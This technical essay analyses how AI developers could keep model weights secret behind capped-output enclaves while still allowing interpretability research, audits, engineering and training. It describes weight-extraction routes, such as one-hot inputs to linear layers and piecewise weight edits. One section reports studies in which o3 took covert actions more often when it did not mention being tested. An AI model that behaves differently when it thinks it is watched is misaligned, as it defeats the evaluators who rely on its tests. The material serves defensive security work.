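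One of the paper's examples uses two unfinished sentences, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. The researcher runs both through a small version of Llama 3.1. At the sixth layer, the server replaces the activations at the end of "Louvre" with those at the end of "Colosseum", a technique called activation patching. The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris". This suggests that the later layers used the patched activations to determine which building the sentence was about.

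In the published example, the server returns the model's entire output. The researcher could instead have the server subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome" and return only the difference. The table shows how much data each choice would return with Llama 3.1 405B if the two sentences total 20 tokens. The last column applies RAND's SL4 limit of 12,700 bits per second for a 1 TB model.

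| Values saved | Data returned | Time under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer | 83 MB | 14 hours |
| All logits | 5 MB | 54 minutes |
| Activations from one layer | 660 KB | 7 minutes |
| One difference between two logits | 2 bytes | 1 millisecond |

A real study would repeat the replacement at many layers and positions to find where it matters. Testing all 126 layers at ten positions gives 1,260 scores, or 2.5 KB. Under RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month, a researcher could save these scores for almost 400,000 pairs of sentences, but every activation for only 12.

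NNsight can also combine many runs into one request, called a session, so that values from one run feed into the next without leaving the server. This lets users train small additions to a model remotely. A common example is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a probe needs about 16,000 numbers, or 33 KB.

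Some probes are much larger. One of the paper's code samples trains and returns a probe that predicts one layer's output from the previous layer's. At Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions, this probe would contain 268 million numbers and use more than half of the monthly quota. It would also roughly copy what the layer does, so an enclave should keep it inside and return only a measure of how well it predicts.

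### Speed and availability

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran models from OPT, an older open-weight family from Meta, both on NDIF and on a computing node reserved for one researcher. They measured how long each setup took to get the model ready and then to perform activation patching on 32 examples.

| Model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | Experiment, own node | Experiment, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
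| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

The experiment itself was slower on NDIF for every model, usually by around half a second. NDIF was faster overall for large models only because it had already loaded them. Someone with a reserved node would make up the loading time after about 27 experiments on the largest OPT model, or about 114 on the larger Llama. So the main benefit is that researchers don't need expensive hardware. For a developer with its own hardware, the more important result is that working remotely usually adds only about half a second, which would hardly bother anyone.

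In a test where up to 100 simulated users shared a model on a single GPU, the typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time. The researchers planned to have the server process several users' requests together.

By 2026, the service was open to anyone in education or research with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It is free and runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Researchers who don't write code can use it through a web application. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* mentions more than 100 universities and laboratories and says users can load other models on request, including training checkpoints.

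NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to run the same system on their own models while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so. NDIF describes NNsight as a way to study a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Researchers do work this way, but NDIF hasn't had to show that its public service can stop a determined user from taking the weights.

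### Two other platforms

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers use an internal system called Garçon to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon dates from 2021 or earlier. It runs any code a researcher writes, so it isn't safe for several people to share one copy of a model, and each user needs a separate copy. Unrestricted code can also read the weights, so moving researchers onto a remote server doesn't remove their read access unless the server also restricts their code or its output. RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow a system like Garçon if it had an output cap.

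Petals, an open-source project, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, each of which holds some of the layers. Researchers run their own code on their own machines, so to change an activation they have to download it, edit it and send it back. In the paper's tests, Petals was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary inference but much slower for activation patching. Petals would be a poor design for a secret model, because the volunteers hold the weights and every edit sends activations across the network.

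### What a secret model would need

NDIF has no reason to stop its users from copying weights that anyone can download. The project's web page, also called *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to model parameters as a feature. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users work with a copy of the parameters and can't directly access the originals. This prevents one user from spoiling another's experiment, but it doesn't protect against theft, because a copy is as useful to a thief as the original. Their tests measured speed and did not include an attempt to steal a model.

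A developer who wants to keep weights secret would have to restrict the operations an experiment can use. A graph is easier to check than ordinary code because the server can examine every operation before running any. NNsight supports 217 basic PyTorch operations, as well as changes to the weights and complete training loops. A safer version would reject any graph that reads a weight directly. NDIF's documentation for remote use also mentions a whitelist of Python modules, a looser control because one module can contain hundreds of functions.

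Checking operations against a strict list can stop the quickest thefts, but the developer still needs to cap the total output. NNsight lets researchers apply a layer out of order, for example to see what the model would answer if it stopped halfway. Someone could use the same feature to feed a linear layer a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which would return one column of the layer's table of weights. Repeating this for every position would reveal the whole table. Banning out-of-order use wouldn't prevent this, since activation patching also works by putting chosen values into a layer.

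The save command is a convenient place to count output. NNsight can calculate the size of each value in advance, so the server could reject an experiment that would exceed the researcher's quota. The server would also have to count error messages, progress reports and printed output, because some of the paper's code samples print trained weights while they run. Like any software quota, this one would still need a separate limit at the enclave's boundary.

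The SL5 Task Force's rule that only tested and signed code may run on the weights would be harder to satisfy. A developer could test and sign the server's software in advance and treat each graph as data. But the graph determines what happens to the weights, so a cautious security team would probably treat it as code, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every experiment. As a compromise, the team could approve templates, such as activation patching with any two sentences at any layer, and let researchers fill in the details.

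Users also need protection from one another. NDIF undoes each user's changes to the model after a run. If the server later processes several users' requests together, it must keep their prompts and activations separate. Waiting times reveal how busy the server is, a leak similar to the one through a shared processor in Lampson's confinement problem. Returning results at fixed intervals would hide most of this information, and researchers could probably tolerate the delay.

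The server should log every graph, the account that sent it and the amount of data returned. NNsight can store a graph as a text file, so a reviewer could later rerun the experiment on a trusted copy of the model to look for tampering, much as a verification server can for text answers.

The skeleton that NNsight gives each user reveals the model's architecture, so it would also have to change. An enclave could offer a list of named points in the model and keep the remaining dimensions private. But a researcher who receives the activations at any point can count them, so hiding the architecture completely would rule out much of the research.

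### Why auditors ask for more than text

Outside auditors have the same problem as academic researchers, except that the models they want to study are secret. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can't test a model rigorously just by sending questions and reading answers. With access to the model's internals, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, look for the mechanism behind an answer, and fine-tune the model to see what abilities its safety training has hidden. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares testing without such access to doing biology without a microscope.

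*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that text access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Results from text access also reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas findings about activations need interpretation. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Text access seems a sensible starting point, since testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions may require only its text output.

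Text is less reliable evidence when a model behaves differently under test. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether this affects the results. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing references to being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary text test could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

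Evaluators can't find suspicions that a model doesn't write down by editing its reasoning. Anthropic looked for these in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written suspicions. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Apollo runs such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but the figures support its main point.

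A remote interface could meet most of these needs with little output. The table uses Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions and 17 bits per token of text.

| Evaluator's task | Work inside the enclave | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning | The model writes 10,000 tokens | 21 KB |
| Look for unwritten suspicion of a test | A probe turns activations into a score | 2 bytes |
| Suppress that suspicion and test again | The server changes activations while the model answers | A 1,000-token answer, 2 KB |
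| Search for inputs that cause failures | The server uses gradients to improve a prompt | A 100-token prompt, 210 bytes |
| Test what fine-tuning can bring back | The server trains the model and keeps the new weights | Test answers, 2 KB each |

Reading the reasoning takes about 10,000 times as much output as reading the probe's score, although developers often consider access to activations the more sensitive of the two. An evaluator who read the reasoning from 10,000 tests would use the whole SL4 limit for about 37 hours, while saving the scores from those tests would use it for about 13 seconds.

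Exploratory work is harder to fit under a cap. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for may want to browse large numbers of activations, and would have to use tools inside the enclave to do it. Apollo Research, whose staff co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, suggests either running the evaluator's programs on the internals without letting anyone copy the internals, or inviting evaluators into a secure room. The room resembles RAND's interface for unlimited-output work, which uses an isolated computer. It is the more flexible option, but evaluators have to travel to it.

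Auditors also have to trust the server. A developer trying to pass an audit could run the experiments on a different model or alter the scores, and a two-byte result gives the auditor little to check. Attestation could help by proving which program and weights produced the result, provided the auditor can inspect the program. A developer that can read the auditor's tests in the server's logs can also train its next model to pass them. An independent organisation could hold the logs, but the developer's security team would still need a way to investigate a suspected theft.

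### Who gets access

The joint work on o3 is one of the clearest recent cases of an outside evaluator receiving deeper access, but that access was to the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. Apollo's examples of research on the activations of closed models come from Anthropic's own staff. Apollo wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as internal ones, unless they can show that it isn't necessary. It notes that the European Union's code of practice already counts access to the raw reasoning and, where appropriate, to activations, gradients and logits as adequate for internal evaluators.

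For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and compared the risks of different kinds of access. The paper recommends that security concerns not delay evaluations that matter for safety, and that developers, evaluators and governments use the same names for levels of access. Shared names would help a developer set output limits, since someone who needs only scores from a probe can work under a much tighter cap than someone who needs full activations.

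Better technology won't guarantee outside access to a model while granting that access remains voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that British officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. An interface that protects the weights would remove one reason to refuse such a request, but a company could still refuse for political or commercial reasons.

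## Engineering work that seems to need the raw weights

A developer's own engineers have more varied tasks than outside researchers, and many are used to opening the weights like any other file. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research breaks its SL3 rule because it gives users full access to the weights. A debugger, for example, lets an engineer pause a running program and print anything in its memory. If the program has loaded the model, one more command can save all the weights to disk.

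Defenders of the rule reply that most of these tasks need calculations on the weights, which a program can do inside the enclave while the engineer stays outside. RAND takes this view of most uses of a model but doesn't go through the engineering tasks one by one. The table does so for the running example, assuming 100 layers with 400 tables of weights each, as a mixture-of-experts model might have, and activations of 7,168 numbers per token, as in Kimi K3. The entries are estimates from these dimensions, not measurements from a working enclave.

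| Task | What the engineer looks at | What has to leave | What can replace access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing numerical errors and loss spikes | Loss, size of gradients, extreme values | 2 to 20 MB | Summaries calculated inside |
| Writing and profiling kernels | Running time, memory use, rounding error | Under 1 MB | Random weights, then one test inside |
| Quantizing | Error in each table, test scores | 160 KB | A public model for development, then code run inside |
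| Converting and resharding files | Whether every number is in the right place | 1.3 MB or less | Numbered dummy weights, then code run inside |
| Merging or editing weights | Test scores, sample answers | 2 MB for 1,000 answers | Code run inside |
| Comparing checkpoints | How much each table changed | 160 KB | Summaries calculated inside |
| Training interpretability tools | Which texts activate which feature | 16 MB | Code run inside; the tool stays there |
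| Repairing a production server | Error codes, temperatures, logs | 1 to 10 MB | A spare server; random weights for testing |

Together, these outputs come to about 50 MB, or 5% of the 1 GB a month that RAND suggests for each approved researcher.

### Tasks that can use dummy weights

Writing kernels, the small programs that accelerators run, is one of the easier jobs to do without the raw weights. A kernel's speed depends mainly on the dimensions of the tables it multiplies, so an engineer can fill tables of the right size with random numbers and time the kernel on an accelerator outside the enclave. This works less well for a mixture of experts, where the weights determine which experts each token uses. Random weights might spread the tokens evenly, while in the real model a few overloaded experts delay the rest. The enclave can send out the number of tokens each expert received, about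 51 KB for 128 experts in each of 100 layers, so that the engineer can reproduce the real distribution.

Random weights also rarely produce the extreme values that occur in trained models and cause some of the worst rounding errors, so the finished kernel has to be tested on the real weights. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, it would also need a signature, because accelerators in an enclave must refuse any unsigned program, down to individual operations. The company would have to check that the new kernel can't leak weights in combination with other kernels. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

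Resharding means dividing the weights among a different number of accelerators, such as when a model moves from 64 chips to 32. The usual mistake is to put a block of numbers in the wrong place. Dummy weights may be better than real ones for finding such mistakes, because the engineer can set each weight's value to its position and see which ones have moved. After the real conversion, a program in the enclave can compare a 32-byte hash of each table before and after. Sending out all 40,000 hashes takes 1.3 MB, but if they all match, the program needs to send only one bit. The same method works for file format changes that don't alter the values.

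Debugging a failed production server can expose the weights. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the cause. On a server that was running the model, the dump could contain a large part of the weights. A program inside the enclave should therefore analyse the dump and send out only the error and the line of code where the crash occurred. A spare server can take over while engineers wipe the broken one and load random weights, so that they can log in and test it freely. They should destroy a faulty storage drive instead of returning it to the manufacturer.

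### Tasks whose results can stay inside

Quantizing stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 8. The engineer tries different settings and measures the error each one causes. With one error figure for each of the 40,000 tables, only 160 KB has to leave the enclave, and the 500 GB of quantized weights stays inside. The engineer can first develop the method on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which is larger than the running example and doesn't need protection from copying.

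Comparing two checkpoints to find where training changed the model most also requires only one number per table of weights. Engineers can't use a public model instead, because they need to compare these particular weights.

Merging combines two fine-tuned versions of a model, for example by averaging their weights. An engineer can send the formula through the interface and look at the merged model's answers. Editing works the same way, but it gives a thief more opportunities. Someone who could set any weight to any value could switch off almost the whole model, so that the output depended only on the few weights that remained. By repeating this, they could copy the model piece by piece, even though the interface never returns the weights themselves. A developer could allow only certain kinds of edit, and should also cap the amount of output.

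Some interpretability tools need an enormous number of activations. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, learns to break activations down into separate features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. Training one on a billion tokens from a single layer takes 14 TB of activations, so the training has to happen inside the enclave. The finished tool should stay there too, because with 100,000 features it would take up 2.9 GB, or almost three months of a researcher's quota. To work out what the features mean, a researcher mostly needs the passages that activate them. If those passages come from a collection the researcher already has, the enclave can send out 20 reference numbers for each feature, or 16 MB in total.

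### A debugging session under a 1 GB quota

Loss spikes are harder because the engineer doesn't know in advance what to ask for. A small stand-in model may not help, since the fault might appear only in the large one. The session below is invented, but its sizes are calculated from the dimensions above, using four bytes per summary figure and two per activation.

The training loss of a fine-tuning run on the 1 TB model jumps. The engineer works outside the enclave and sends in seven requests.

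| Request | Data returned |
|---|---|
| 1. Loss at each of the last 10,000 steps | 40 KB |
| 2. Size of the gradient in each layer, for 200 steps around the jump | 80 KB |
| 3. Four statistics for each table in the suspect layer, for the same 200 steps | 1.3 MB |
| 4. Distribution of the activations entering the suspect table, in 1,000 ranges, for the same steps | 800 KB |
| 5. Reference numbers and peak values of the 1,000 passages with the largest activations | 12 KB |
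| 6. All activations entering that table for one passage of 1,000 tokens | 14.3 MB |
| 7. Loss in two repeats of 500 steps each | 4 KB |
| Total | 16.6 MB |

The first result shows when the loss jumped, and the second shows that the gradients in layer 61 started growing shortly before that. The statistics point to one expert in that layer, whose values are too large for the 8-bit number format. The fourth result shows that most activations are normal and a few are huge. The engineer uses the reference numbers to look up the passages in a copy of the training data outside the enclave and finds long runs of one repeated character, probably from a damaged web page.

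A few of the 7,168 positions account for all the huge values in the raw activations. The engineer then has the enclave repeat the 500 steps around the jump twice, once without the damaged passages and once with a 16-bit format for the affected table. The loss stays level both times. The engineer removes the passages and keeps the 16-bit format in case similar text turns up again.

The whole session uses 1.7% of the monthly quota, so the engineer could run about 60 like it each month. Speed is a bigger problem, because RAND's other SL3 example limits a server to 400 KB an hour. At that rate the results would take 41 hours to arrive, including 36 for the sixth request. If the engineer instead asked for the average size of the activations at each position, the server would return 29 KB in about four minutes and the engineer would see the same pattern. All the session's results would then arrive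 in less than six hours.

The quota is also easy to use up by accident. If the engineer forgot to name a layer in the sixth request, the server would return the activations from all 100 layers, which come to 1.4 GB, more than the month's allowance. RAND says developers may need better tools to prevent this. The server could require confirmation before returning anything above, say, 10 MB. It should also stop without losing a long calculation when the quota runs out.

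### Tinker, a service for training by remote calls

Engineers already do some of this work without holding the weights. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025 that fine-tunes models on the company's own computing clusters, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and controls the training through remote calls. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes the main ones:

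- `forward_backward` takes the customer's examples and a loss function, runs the model, and adds up the gradients on the server.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the model.
- `sample` has the current version of the model write text.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint on the server.

Tinker's customers choose the data, the loss function, the learning rate and the order of the calls. Tinker divides the work among GPUs and handles hardware failures. *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, from the University of Virginia, describes those two tasks as "where most of the engineering pain lives". SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that customers can test the model while it trains and return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong.

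Tinker offers the most common loss functions by name, but customers can also write their own. According to Fireworks AI, a company that supports the same software, the server handles a custom loss function by running the model forwards and returning the log probability of each target token. The customer's computer calculates the loss and how it would change with each of these values. It sends those gradients back, and the server uses them to run the model backwards. As with RAND's forward and backward functions, the loss function never has access to the weights.

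Tinker's interface is much narrower than those two functions, though. At four bytes per value and one value per token, a 1 GB quota covers 250 million tokens. If RAND's forward function returned the final layer's activations, the same quota would cover only about 70,000 tokens at Kimi K3's dimensions. But a loss function in Tinker can use only the probabilities and the customer's own data, so a researcher couldn't, for instance, train a model to keep its activations close to those of an earlier version.

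Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that these few calls are enough for most of the algorithms people use to train models, and that this is good for security. It also points out that the server can process many customers' requests together, because the customers share one large model and differ only in their small LoRA adapters. A developer might therefore want such an interface for efficiency alone, which makes engineers more likely to accept it.

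Tinker wasn't built to keep weights secret, however. It works with open-weight models, including Thinking Machines' own Inkling, which anyone can download in full, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. Several of its features would need changes in an enclave:

- Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the technical reference for version 0.38.0, lists gradients among the results of the main training call. For a 100 MB adapter, a full set at the same precision would use up the quota in ten steps. An enclave should return only the loss and a few statistics.
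- The same reference includes an example that requests probabilities for two possible tokens at one position. Without a limit on this number, someone could collect enough values to recover the model's last layer.
- Customers can download their adapters, though not the model underneath, as Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains. Tinkex's *Checkpoint Management*, the guide to an independent program for using the service, mentions files from 100 MB to several gigabytes, so one download could exceed the monthly quota.
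- Customers can have the server encrypt exported files with their own keys. This protects their privacy, but an enclave's monitoring software couldn't inspect such a file on its way out.

Tinker's training calls don't return activations or let customers run their own kernels. Customers can choose between two optimizers but can't supply a different one. Thinking Machines' original documentation listed image input and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, as future features. Tinker has since added image input but still trains only adapters. Full fine-tuning is possible through remote calls, because Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar interface that also offers it. An enclave could offer it too, as long as the fully trained weights stayed on the server.

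A remote service can handle a numerical problem without sending out the data behind it, as a newer Tinker feature shows. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write answers and another trains it on them. The two may round numbers differently, which can make training fail, according to Thinking Machines' *What's new*. Customers can now ask Tinker to record extra information about each answer as the model writes it. The information stays on the server, and the customer's training request refers to it by an ID. Thinking Machines says the method kept training stable in its own tests but describes it as an early version that may change.

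Tinker also handles storage limits in a way that would suit an output quota. When customers on the free plan reach the limit, the service saves one last checkpoint and stops, and they can continue from there once they make room or pay for more.

### Slower work and code review

How much the interface hinders engineers depends mostly on how long they wait between attempts. The remote connection adds little, usually about half a second in the National Deep Inference Fabric's tests. A custom loss in Tinker needs an extra forward pass, according to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, this adds about a third to the total. The newer version can avoid the extra pass by running some custom losses on the server, but an enclave would then have to check their code.

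Review can take much longer. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a security review before any sensitive action and warns that this may cause a significant delay. The benchmark would let the engineer in the example run new code under an output cap without approval for each request, so the session could be over in a day or two. Under the SL5 draft, which allows only tested and signed code, the session would take more than a week if the engineer wrote new code for each of the seven requests and every review took a working day. But the first six requests could use templates the company had approved in advance, and only the repeat with a different number format might need a new review.

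Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider similar drawbacks to protecting a company's techniques. They expect noticeable restrictions on everyday work from the third of their five security levels. At the fifth, they allow no exceptions to the rules, even when systems are down. They think protecting techniques conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, because techniques also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. Their assessment and RAND's warning about delays are both qualitative, so neither shows how many hours an engineering team would lose.

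A ban on exceptions would cause the most trouble during an outage, when an engineer who would normally log in to the failing server might have to wait for a second person to approve a repair program. The company can reduce the delay by keeping spare servers, signing diagnostic programs in advance and having two authorised people on call, all of which cost money. For faults that nobody anticipated, engineers could use the isolated room that RAND describes.

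These restrictions hinder coding agents more than people. An agent can change a program, run it, read the results and try again many times an hour, so each delay sets it back more than it would a person. It also reads much more than the human researchers for whom RAND suggested the quota. An agent that read 1 MB of logs after each attempt and made 100 attempts a day would use up the monthly gigabyte in ten days.

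Agents can still do much of the work outside the enclave. They can write kernels, test conversions on dummy weights and develop quantization methods on public models at full speed, and only the final version has to wait for approval. At the fourth security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would prohibit coding assistants that run on someone else's servers. A frontier AI company should find this rule easier to follow than most other companies would, since it can run its own model on its own isolated network.

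Investigating a loss spike is harder because every question concerns the real weights. An agent inside the enclave could read all the logs and send out a one-page diagnosis of about 5 KB. But it would have to write and run new code as it went, which the SL5 draft allows only outside the enclave. An agent outside could work through a set of signed queries, as the engineer in the example mostly did, and submit any new code for review. Another AI system could check it first, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design inputs to fool AI reviewers. People would still have to approve changes to sensitive code, and agents could easily write changes faster than people could read them.

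## Training and checkpointing inside the enclave

Most engineering tasks need only a small result calculated from the weights, but training moves the weights themselves between machines thousands of times a day. A developer who wants to cap output from the enclave must keep all of that traffic inside it, so the enclave has to include the whole training cluster and its storage.

### One training step

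During training, the running example takes up 14 TB. The accelerators calculate with 16-bit weights, which fill 2 TB. A single training step often changes a weight by less than a 16-bit number can record, so the training program also keeps a 32-bit master copy, which adds 4 TB. Adam, a widely used optimizer, stores two more 32-bit numbers for each weight, the running averages of its gradients and of their squares, which add the other 8 TB.

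Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, give the usable memory of one NVIDIA B200 accelerator as 183 GB. Storing 14 TB would take at least 77 of them, with no room left for gradients or activations. The developer therefore divides each copy of the model among a group of accelerators, and trains many groups at once on different text. In a common arrangement, one step works like this:

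1. Each accelerator fetches the parts of the first layer that it lacks from the others in its group, does its share of the calculation, deletes the borrowed weights and moves on to the next layer.
2. The group works backwards through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight.
3. The groups combine their gradients, so that they all make the same change to the model.
4. Each accelerator updates its part of the master copy and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step.

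Some developers leave the weights in place and pass activations instead, which avoids the borrowing in the first stage. The groups still have to exchange gradients, which at 16 bits are as large as the weights. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each machine sends and receives 1.34 TB per step, and they consider ten seconds a reasonable step length. At that pace, a group training the running example would send 2 TB of gradients 8,640 times a day, or about 17,000 TB. RAND's SL4 limit of 50 GB a year would allow one 2 TB exchange every 40 years.

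An enclave that only runs inference can be small, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic of 2 to 3 GB per second between two servers during training, but only about 10 KB per second during text inference. A developer could cap the output of each group of inference machines separately, but the same cap on each group of training machines would stop the training.

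### Checkpoints and restarts

When an accelerator fails, the training program usually has to go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. Frequent checkpoints waste time on writing, and infrequent ones waste time on repeated work. If writing a checkpoint interrupts training for w minutes, failures occur every M minutes on average, and the developer saves every t minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

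w/t + t/(2M)

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t = √(2wM).

M shrinks as the cluster grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its simulations that each chip fails once a year, a rate it calls aggressive. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would have a failure every 53 minutes. The table shows the effect of this failure rate on the running example if writing a checkpoint took one minute, and the effect if the chips were five times as reliable.

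| | One failure per chip per year | One failure per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 53 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Best interval between checkpoints | 10 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Checkpoints a day | 140 | 63 |
| Data written a day | 2,000 TB | 900 TB |
| Data read back after failures, per day | 380 TB | 77 TB |

At the SL4 limit, sending one 14 TB checkpoint out of the enclave would take 280 years. Encrypting it would not help, because the cap counts encrypted bytes too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that a company may keep a finished model's encrypted weights in cloud storage, but a training enclave could send its checkpoints there only if the developer exempted them from the cap. Checkpoint storage therefore has to be inside the enclave.

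Every checkpoint is also another copy of the model for the developer to track. The SL5 draft has no rule for counting or deleting checkpoints. The developer could encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and destroy the key when the checkpoint is no longer needed. Destroying a key is quicker and more reliable than overwriting 14 TB spread over many drives. The developer could then count the usable checkpoints by counting the remaining keys.

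Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise important operations on protected models, but nobody could approve 140 checkpoints a day by hand. The developer would have to approve the checkpointing program and the location it may write to once, then require two people's approval only to move a checkpoint elsewhere or open it with a different program.

### Encrypting traffic inside the cluster

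A thief who has taken over a server or attached a device to a cable inside the enclave can read unencrypted weights as they pass between accelerators. The cap would still limit how fast he could send them across the boundary, but a technician could carry them out on a drive. The SL5 draft therefore requires encryption on the links between accelerators. The accelerators must also verify one another's identity, without relying on their host servers, before they exchange data.

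Data that passes through a server needs protection from the server too. Under the draft, an accelerator has to block the server's access to its memory before it decrypts incoming data, and encrypt outgoing data before it restores access. A checkpoint would therefore be encrypted before it reached the server and the storage system.

A checkpoint's encryption key can't exist only in the accelerator that wrote the checkpoint, because that accelerator may fail. The key service has to be able to release the key to a replacement accelerator, and the service needs a backup, since losing the keys would destroy the whole training run.

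Encrypting checkpoints shouldn't take long. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between a protected accelerator and its server. If 128 accelerators split a 14 TB checkpoint, each would send its 109 GB in about 11 seconds. With 1,000 accelerators, it would take less than two seconds, so storage speed would probably matter more than encryption.

### How much encryption slows training

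The early estimates were discouraging. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU has a full copy of a small model and the GPUs combine their gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, the gradients take 2(n − 1) stages to go around, and at each stage every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If the program divides the gradients into k batches, each GPU performs

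4k(n − 1)

of these operations per training step. The language model GPT-2 XL sends 142 batches, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs.

Lee and colleagues found that encryption made training 8.7 times slower on average across six models, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL. They trained GPT-2 XL on one example at a time per GPU, which left little computation to overlap with communication. Larger batches reduced its slowdown to about threefold. But NVIDIA had not yet released the software for encrypted training on several GPUs, so they imitated it with their own programs.

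In 2026, Asad and Grunseid were able to test the actual protection on a server with eight B200 accelerators. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they ran each test with and without protection on the same machine.

| Model in training | Unprotected step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
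| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The researchers attribute the whole increase to encrypted communication between the accelerators and found almost no effect on the calculations. They recommend 16-bit training because of the 24% result. That result may not apply to other 8-bit setups, since their 8-bit setup was slower than 16-bit training even without encryption.

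A 13% increase would add 12 days to a 90-day training run. That is expensive, but much less so than losing the model. The larger uncertainty is whether the 13% figure holds for thousands of accelerators. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's newer B300 can form protected groups of one, two, four or eight accelerators, but it does not cover the network between servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that network either.

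They do explain why it could be slow. Accelerators normally exchange data with the network card directly, but the protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the server at about 10 GB per second per accelerator. Suppose 128 accelerators share one copy of the model in the running example. Each holds 15.6 GB of gradients and sends about 31 GB per step to combine them with those of the other groups. This takes three seconds, or six if sending and receiving share the same encryption capacity. Part of the transfer could overlap with calculation, but it could still add much more than 13% to a ten-second step. A new standard for connecting devices, TDISP, should eventually allow the direct path inside the protected area, but the hardware and software that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it.

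The protected mode also switches off NVIDIA's tools for timing individual kernels, because a thief could use detailed timings to learn about protected data. Engineers who need those measurements have to take them on unprotected machines with dummy weights.

### Training at several sites

A developer may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough electricity or accelerators. But the SL5 draft confines each enclave to one facility and allows large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible.

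They offer one example of what might still work, and call it speculative. Several sites would run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on drives carried between them. In ordinary training with ten-second steps, each site would run 8,640 steps between exchanges, far more than in any of the experiments described below. Reinforcement learning steps take longer because the model first has to write its answers. If a step took ten minutes, each site would run only 144 steps between exchanges, which seems more realistic.

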